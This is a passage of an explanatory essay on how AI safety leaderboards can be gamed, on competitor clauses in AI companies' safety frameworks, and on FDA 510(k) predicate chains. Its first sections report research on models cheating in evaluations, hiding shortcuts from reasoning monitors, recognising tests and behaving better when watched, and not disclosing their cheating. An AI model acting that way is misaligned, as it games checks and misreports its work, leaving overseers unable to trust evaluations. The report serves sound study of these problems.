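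A developer's score can improve without any safety work if the benchmark measures something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave dozens of models a capability score based on their results on ordinary ability tests, and found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with it. For instance, one benchmark meant to measure truthfulness used questions about common misconceptions, and models that knew more tended to do better. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

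Newer safety rankings seem less closely tied to capability. When the Center for AI Safety launched its dashboard, Gemini 3 Pro led on capability but came ninth on the Risk Index. AISI likewise found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods have a substantial effect. On this evidence, a developer can't expect its next model to score better on cheating just because it is more capable.

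Developers may also be able to choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a capability ranking in which visitors choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions and a rival's single entry were equally good, and scores differed only by luck, the best of the 27 would have a 27 in 28 chance of beating the rival. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper. Gray Swan's policy of publishing every result should prevent this kind of selection if it covers every version the company tests for the tracker.

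Developers can also improve a model's score by training it on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that when Anthropic researchers did this with older Claude models, the test score improved but the results of separate audits did not. Other kinds of training they tried generalised better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being in the situation. Both approaches can produce a good score, so a leaderboard alone can't show which one a developer used.

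A developer can even hide bad behaviour by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (2026) reported that it had mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A tester who counted only the shortcuts discussed in the reasoning would have overstated the improvement.

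When developers penalise cheating that an automated monitor detects, the model may likewise learn to cheat in ways that the monitor can't see, according to Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Their alternative lets the model learn from the detected cheating, but confines what it learns to a set of parameters that they delete after training. In their experiments this also removed some cheating that the monitor had missed, though they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

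A company under pressure to lower its model's cheating rate on a leaderboard will probably start with the cheating that testers can find. If the model then cheats less often but more subtly, its rank will rise while customers become less likely to notice when something is wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use because it can tell the difference. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed AI models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. The best models told them apart far better than chance, though less reliably than people did.

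Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models they studied often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

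High-ranking models can have this problem too. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter notes that Anthropic's own audit of Claude Opus 4.5, then first on the Risk Index, found that the model tended to notice when it was being evaluated. That awareness may have improved its score relative to rivals that noticed fewer tests. But awareness doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer, and Hoang's chess prompt stated that it was an evaluation.

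Tests can also differ from real use in more obvious ways. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists evaluations that run with a fraction of the computing power models have in deployment. A model with less time to work on a problem may find fewer ways to cheat or do harm.

### Keeping the tests honest

Private test items, such as Gray Swan's, make it harder to train a model on the answers. But they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair, which matters because Hoang's experiment suggests that the exact wording can decide the result. The questions don't stay fully secret either, because testing a model that runs on its developer's computers means sending them there. Keeping items private also doesn't stop a model from recognising an unfamiliar test by its style.

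The public also has to trust the organisation that holds the questions. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A client could use these to find and fix weaknesses before its model appears in the public ranking. Fixes that also work outside the tests benefit everyone, but fixes that work only on Gray Swan's kind of test would raise the client's rank without making its model safer elsewhere.

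Testers can also replace their questions regularly. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public contests in which people compete to get past anonymous models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 157,308 succeeded. Collecting attacks this way is expensive, and Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the latest version of the contest offers $300,000.

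As with school exams, new questions make scores harder to compare over time. In the November contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the strongest model and 11.4% against the weakest. If both figures doubled in the next contest, the models might have become less safe or the participants more skilled. Running an unchanged set of private tests alongside the contests would help researchers tell which had happened, until developers learned what was in the set. Barlevy and Neal proposed a similar second exam for schools.

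Audits can catch some of the gaming that secrecy and new questions miss. Some audits examine what the model did during a test, not just its final score. Hamin and Edelman write in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has found agents cheating in its tests and has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for more cases. Other audits look for flaws in the test itself. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected past cases of cheating, identified eight recurring flaws in benchmarks and built a system that searches for them automatically.

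Auditors can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In AISI's study, the models' answers didn't reliably disclose cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention it either. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, which slows the work. At worst, cheating can invalidate an evaluation completely, and AISI says it significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the research group METR. AISI also warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time for these checks, and that more capable models may cheat in ways that neither the reviewers nor their tools can detect.

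## Clauses that tie a company's safeguards to its competitors'

Companies can ignore the scorecards and leaderboards that outsiders publish, but several AI developers have written comparisons with competitors into their own safety frameworks. A rival's conduct can therefore change which safeguards their models get. Most of these clauses let a company do less when a competitor does less. Anthropic's latest policy also has clauses that would require it to do more.

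### Marginal risk and its baselines

The clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), contrasts it with absolute risk, the total risk. Marginal risk is generally easier to measure because testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model, while nobody has good data on how often AI will cause a catastrophe.

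The baseline can be human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose an amateur using a new model with no safeguards has a 32% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| Baseline | Amateur's chance of success at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
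|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 27 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 10% | 22 points |
| The company's previous model | 24% | 8 points |
| A competitor's current model | 30% | 2 points |

The new model is equally dangerous in every row. If models keep improving, a company that always uses 2023 as its baseline will report growing risk, while one that uses its competitor's latest model may report a small risk every year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests 2023 as the baseline for one threshold, which concerns models that could substitute for the few specialists able to develop new biological or chemical weapons.

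Other industries also use marginal risk, but usually to hold newcomers to the existing standard. European transport regulators, for example, apply the principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

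### What the clauses allow

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025 in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, has the most conditions. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own corresponding safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.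 In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal obligations and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival stops OpenAI from letting its safeguards fall below a careless competitor's, but it wouldn't stop a general decline. In the first section's example, the scores of five developers halved while their ranks stayed the same. If all five had OpenAI's clause and E's safeguards weakened, D could weaken its own and still be ahead of E, then C could weaken its own and still be ahead of D, and so on up to A. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, so the clause's safety depends on how well OpenAI can judge that risk.

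Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It deleted that line in September but kept narrower comparisons. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it still listed as the latest in July, has two. First, when a model becomes capable enough for its misuse to be dangerous, the company considers the abilities and safeguards of other publicly available models in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the framework, releasing another model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. Second, the company can accept its protection against theft of a model as adequate if it matches or exceeds the protection that others give to similar models.

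The same document does not list other companies' models as a factor in deciding how to deploy a model that could automate AI research, though the security comparison still applies there. OpenAI must stay ahead of its rivals, but neither comparison requires this of Google DeepMind. A company that treats its security as adequate because it matches its peers' risks a race to adequacy, since the peers may all be badly protected. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, found it an improvement overall but still reliant on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

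Meta's February 2025 framework makes a comparison with other models part of its risk threshold. A model reaches the "critical" level only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this would mean that if Meta's model and a rival's could each help a terrorist build the same weapon, neither would be critical, because the terrorist could use either one.

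Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without the exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five operators liable. An AI company might also be held liable, particularly if it had recognised a risk, installed a safeguard and then removed it because a competitor had none.

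Microsoft and Amazon are less specific. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including models that anyone can download. Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other companies' models.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting government authorities. The example given was an emergency in which a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defence.

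In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception, which had applied only when another developer was a bad actor and catastrophe was imminent. Under the new version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

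That exception was still in force in May 2025, but the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did not mention it. The summary described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It plans, for instance, to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, which it calls ASL-3. These include filters, controls on who can bypass them, and security measures. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include protecting the most capable models from theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to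 following these recommendations on its own.

The rewrite also removed the language that implied Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, explains that the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards for future models and strengthens them if competitors do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

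Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, including in circumstances its commitments don't cover. In the current version, 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in such circumstances, but it doesn't specify a level of risk at which it must pause.

The current policy also restricts arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is small, it must report what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve such reports. If marginal risk plays a major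 role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

### Anthropic's three commitments about competitors

An appendix to the policy describes what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automating AI research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it contributed to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

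| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does |
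| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The first two commitments don't cover the case that worries Anthropic most, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. If four of five leading developers had strong safeguards and the fifth didn't, neither commitment would apply. Anthropic might still choose to be careful, but the fifth company's carelessness would have released it from the obligation.

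The new wording also changes what happens when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its rivals. Under the 2024 clause, it couldn't lower its safeguards unless it had grounds for thinking that a competitor was careless. Now the second commitment doesn't apply unless Anthropic has strong evidence that its competitors are careful. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases and says it will have to use its best judgment.

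Suppose every company is willing to adopt strong safeguards, but only when it sees the others doing so. They all have reason to stay careful if they start out that way, but if they start out lax, each can wait for the others to move first. Anthropic hopes companies will avoid this waiting by showing one another evidence of their safeguards, which could prevent an accidental race to the bottom.

The third commitment raises safeguards more reliably because only one competitor has to do better. It compares each safeguard with the best performer's, so Anthropic can't escape it by pointing to a company that does worse. Williams and Freund think it supports a race to the top, and they encourage other companies to copy it. But it doesn't require a delay, and it doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more than they cost its competitor or that no company has built yet.

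### The case for making promises conditional

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on what every leading developer does, so a company that stops alone can bear the full burden of stopping while the danger continues elsewhere. If the careful companies pause and the others don't, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful companies would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

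Amodei's account of the race to the top gives Anthropic another reason to stay near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Leading companies have more of this influence, though by Amodei's account a company that isn't in the lead still has some. Amodei also acknowledges a real tension, because being ahead speeds up the whole field.

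Roger Dearnaley illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic thinks advanced AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only a 60% chance when someone else does, then by its own estimate stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

That conclusion depends on how the others respond. Suppose a pause might persuade every company to slow down, and a general slowdown would have a 95% chance of going well. Anthropic should then pause if it thinks the chance of persuading them is above 57%, and carry on if the chance is much lower. The argument also depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. Every company could believe that about itself, and then they would all carry on.

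Anthropic's decision to drop its old promise can also be defended as candid, even if Anthropic is wrong about the race. Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they think was the best option.

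The old policy's thresholds created a similar problem. Crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that its models had crossed it. Anthropic now has less to lose by reporting that a model is dangerous. This may make its reports more honest, but Anthropic may also go ahead with the model.

### What a company would have to know about its rival

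Williams and colleagues wrote their critique in October 2025, when OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's broader exception were both in force. Both companies argued that lowering their safeguards would add little to the total risk when a competitor had already created the danger. To support this argument, a company would have to assess the competitor's model and safeguards, then show that total risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how to do this.

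Companies struggle to judge even their own models, as Anthropic found when its biology tests gave ambiguous results, and they usually have worse information about a competitor's. The competitor may use different tests or exaggerate its results. A company that overestimates a rival's model could then weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

A competitor's safeguards are even harder to judge, since companies keep some of them secret for security or commercial reasons. Outside testing can show whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but it may miss precautions that the developer took before release. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly establish that a competitor's are weaker. A company under pressure to release a model also has a reason to judge its own safeguards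 too favorably and its competitor's too harshly.

These two objections are serious but may weaken as testing improves. Companies have already collaborated on some evaluations. FAR.AI's security leaderboard of July 2026 also compares several models' safeguards under identical conditions, a comparison the critique found missing. Such tests could support a claim that a competitor's defences against misuse are weaker, but they can't show how well it protects its models from theft or monitors them internally.

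The last step would remain difficult even with perfect information about the competitor. In the hypothetical laboratory example, a competitor's unprotected model gives an amateur a 30% chance of success, and the new model would give 32% without safeguards. The 2-percentage-point difference is the full effect of removing the safeguards only if every amateur knows about the competitor's model and can easily use it.

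Suppose only 40% of amateurs would find that model, and the rest would try the better-known new one. If the new model's safeguards work, the rest have the same 5% chance of success as someone with no AI. The average chance is then 15% (0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5%). Without the safeguards, everyone can use the new model and the average rises to 32%. Removing the safeguards more than doubles the risk, even though the competitor's model was already available.

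Attackers may also gain from having both models. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that people can do more harm by combining models with different strengths than by using either one alone. Misuse risk would stay the same only if attackers knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing extra from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

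A company has even less excuse to loosen its safeguards against accidents because a competitor's are weak. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, or encourages a user who is considering suicide, the harm depends on how many people use that chatbot. A competitor's unsafe chatbot endangers its own users without making the first company's users any safer.

The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with each risky model. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one such model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, and adding a second could double the risk. If the models' risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, with two models, 4.9% with five, and 9.6% with ten.

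Assuming that the models fail independently is a simplification. If they share a flaw that makes them fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total could stay at 1%. But Williams and colleagues warn that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could push the total above 2%. To claim that its model adds almost nothing to the total, a company would have to show that the model would fail only when its competitor's did. Showing that the two models have similar capabilities and safeguards wouldn't be enough.

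### How small increases add up

A company could perform all three steps correctly and still contribute to a large increase in risk. The frameworks allow increases that are "small" or not "meaningful" without specifying how large an increase can be. Suppose companies count any increase under 10% as small, and five companies each lower their safeguards twice, raising total risk by just under 10% each time. Together, the ten changes would multiply total risk by almost 2.6.

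This happens because each company compares its change with the risk at the time. If companies measured against the original level instead, the second change would already break the limit. Williams and colleagues warn of this kind of baseline drift, which can also occur when regulators approve medical devices by comparing each one with an earlier device.

Safeguards could also fall suddenly if one company abandoned a precaution and several others then invoked their clauses at once to avoid a competitive disadvantage. The least responsible developer would in effect set the industry's standard. The Frontier Model Forum, to which several of these companies belong, has warned that the use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and has suggested that companies harmonise their practices.

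Companies also have reasons not to use the clauses. Lowering safeguards could damage public trust and make a company easier to sue. Careful companies may find it easier to attract customers and staff, and they are better prepared for regulation. These pressures probably deter a sudden public retreat more than a series of small changes, which would attract less attention.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy partly addresses the critique by requiring the company to publish the comparisons it relies on. But the same difficulties affect the policy's new commitments. If Anthropic underestimates its competitors' safeguards, it may wrongly conclude that it doesn't have to match them.

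### A mixed verdict and a loss of trust

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They liked the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains every three to six months why it thinks it should proceed. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Williams and Freund also welcomed the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

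Williams and Freund were mainly concerned that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, while pausing to keep it would have credibly warned everyone else. If Anthropic instead reports that the risk is unacceptable and then justifies deployment, the effect won't be the same. They were less worried than some critics because they had doubted Anthropic would ever pause, and because the exception had always made the promise conditional.

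Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it, even though the exception was in the text.

The loss of trust also weakens the race to the top. If recruits choose a company for its safety promises, those promises must still hold after they join. Anthropic's original argument also depended on the pause rule, which was supposed to make safety work a condition of growth. The new roadmap is meant to create similar pressure, but its goals are not binding, and Anthropic sets them and grades its own progress. The AI Safety Index's reviewers nevertheless gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade after the change.

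The effect on other companies may matter more than the effect on Anthropic. Many modelled their frameworks on its policy, and Williams and Freund feared that these companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. Such promises would be a relatively small burden, so the collective action problem is a weak reason for leaving them out.

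### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had slowed down without waiting for its competitors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. No safety or security incident prompted the delay.

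Six weeks is a substantial delay when, as Amodei says, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision shows that Anthropic thought it could raise its own standard and stay competitive without a matching promise from its rivals. It doesn't show that the company would accept a delay long enough to lose its position, which is the situation the collective action argument addresses. A reader of StanislavKrym's post also asked whether the company might have reached a natural break between training runs, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

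The delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate covers only timing, and the delay could still reduce risk considerably if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal.

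Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimates. Gould and Bostock explain that the wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

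Critics thought the offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait inadequate. He had earlier argued that the companies needed to stop. Lifland welcomed the steps but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination. No company could achieve that alone, so on this point the critics accept Anthropic's premise about collective action.

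Williams and Freund had argued in March that, by its own logic, Anthropic should do more to promote regulation. The November essay proposes laws that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous models, and make every company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These laws would remove much of the excuse for competitor clauses, because a company could no longer gain an advantage by skipping the precautions.

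### What European and American rules could change

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. As Williams and colleagues read it, a company may apparently consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect its own model from theft (Commitment 6, on security). It is less clear whether a company may also cite a competitor when deciding how to prevent harm from its model's use (Commitment 5, on safety).

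The distinction has some logic, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can already download an equally capable one. The same argument is much weaker for the safeguards on a model in public use, which also protect people who would never have looked for the downloadable one. Even for security, Google DeepMind's comparison is broader, because it covers other companies' models in general and not only open ones. A closed model with poor security is still closed until someone steals it, so it gives a company less reason than an open model does to leave its own model exposed.

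Companies may therefore have clauses in their voluntary frameworks that they couldn't rely on in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish separate documents about their legal obligations, so the voluntary framework alone doesn't show which safeguards a company must maintain.

In the United States, a common minimum may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September 2026. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's.

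If the accord leads to minimum standards that require particular safeguards, they could limit how far the competitor clauses let a company lower its own. OpenAI, for example, could still lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not below the minimum. If the standards only require companies to have procedures and keep records, a company could comply while lowering its safeguards to match a competitor's. The standards could also be relative themselves if they are based on what companies already do.

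Embedded evaluators could make a difference even if the standards are weak. A company that wants to invoke a competitor clause must currently guess at much of what its rival does, but evaluators inside the rival could check. The evaluators' published findings about Anthropic's competitors could supply the strong evidence that Anthropic's second commitment requires, which would oblige Anthropic to match those competitors' safeguards or delay its own models. But that commitment covers every competitor with a highly capable model, including any that never signed the accord.

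## Medical devices and air pollution: legal standards taken from existing practice

AI companies wrote their own clauses about competitors and can change them, but two American laws make similar comparisons binding. One lets a company sell a new medical device if it is as safe and effective as a device already on the market, and almost any existing device can serve as the reference point. The other requires factories to keep up with the cleanest factories in their industry.

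### Clearing a device by comparison

Before 1976, companies could generally sell a medical device in the United States without prior review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress then divided devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in Class I, infusion pumps in Class II and implantable pacemakers in Class III. Class III devices were supposed to go through *premarket approval*, which requires the manufacturer to provide reasonable assurance, with clinical data, that the device is safe and effective.

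Most other devices that need a review use a quicker route called 510(k). The manufacturer compares its device with one or more *predicates*, which are devices already legally on the market with a similar intended use. If the technology differs, the FDA considers whether the difference could make the new device less safe or effective. Since 1990 it has been able to demand clinical studies to find out. If the FDA finds the devices "substantially equivalent", the manufacturer can start selling, and other manufacturers can use the new device as a predicate.

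New technology rarely stops the FDA from finding a device equivalent. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA commissioned, reports that about 15% of the Class II and III submissions decided in 2005–2007 had new technological characteristics. The FDA found 99.5% of those devices equivalent.

A finding of substantial equivalence means only that the new device is no less safe and effective than its predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976, which nobody had systematically assessed. According to the Institute of Medicine, Congress intended the 510(k) route as a short-term expedient while the FDA classified the devices already on sale. It instead became the normal way to market. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, counted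 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017, and only 310 that it approved through the stricter route.

Chains of predicates allow baseline drift because the FDA can judge each of a long series of changes harmless without ever comparing the last device with the first. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how loose readings of terms such as "intended use" have let manufacturers win clearance for greatly altered and even novel devices as equivalents of established products.

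A single device can also have more than 100 descendants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identified 11 such meshes, including Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976 and has 183. The FDA's public database held no clinical data for any of the 11.

### The ancestors of a metal hip

Most artificial hips have a metal ball that moves in a plastic socket, but in a metal-on-metal hip both parts are metal. These hips were in Class III, but the law let older types of Class III device use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required full applications. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to schedule the end of this exception. In December 2012, 19 types of device were still using it.

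*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the lineage of the ASR XL, a hip implant made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. The FDA cleared the implant in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its lineage goes back more than five decades and includes 95 devices, including 52 different socket components and 15 different heads and sleeves.

DePuy's first ASR hip was cleared in August 2005 by comparison with an earlier DePuy metal hip, one from Wright Medical, and a set of heads and adapter sleeves, according to Innolitics' *DePuy ASR Modular Acetabular Cup System* (2005). The 2008 submission named seven predicates, including the first ASR hip and the same Wright Medical hip. Innolitics' *DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System* (2008) quotes DePuy's explanation that the change was "simply being made to add additional cup sizes" and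 reports its claim that this raised no new safety issues.

A study in *The Lancet* found that the failure rate of metal-on-metal hips rose by 2% with each extra millimetre of head diameter, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The first ASR heads ranged from 39 to 55 mm in diameter, and the 2008 submission added heads of up to 63 mm, in steps of 2 mm. If the relation held over the whole range, each step would raise the failure rate by only about 4%, but the largest head would fail about 60% more often than the smallest. A reviewer who compared each size with the next one down might never see a worrying difference.

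The Australian joint registry reported in September 2008, two months after the clearance, that surgeons were having to replace the device unusually often. DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". By 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year rate of repeat surgery at about 13%, more than four times the rate for hip replacements overall. DePuy recalled the device worldwide in August 2010. About 93,000 patients worldwide had received some version of the ASR, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

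Doctors therefore also discovered the problem by comparing the implant with its peers. The registries compared its failure rate in patients with that of all other hip implants. DePuy had instead compared the implant's design and materials with those of predicate devices that it chose itself. According to a summary on the medical blog GeriPal, DePuy matched components of its hip to components of various other devices and never had to show that its components worked together.

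The case is weaker evidence against the 510(k) route for ordinary devices than it looks, because Congress had intended Class III devices to go through premarket approval. But the FDA let any device on this route use a predicate with a poor record. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that even a device that its maker has recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

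### Recalls that run in families

Two studies in *JAMA* in January 2023 examined whether devices do worse when their predicates have had problems. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) looked at 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the lowest-risk class of device but the most serious class of recall, for faults likely to cause serious harm or death. The study identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. New devices cleared through a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as matched devices whose predicates had no such recall.

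The second study had a far larger sample and found a weaker link. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018, of which 11.4% had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020. Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. But only 0.8% of the sample cited predicates with that many ongoing recalls, and 94% cited predicates with none.

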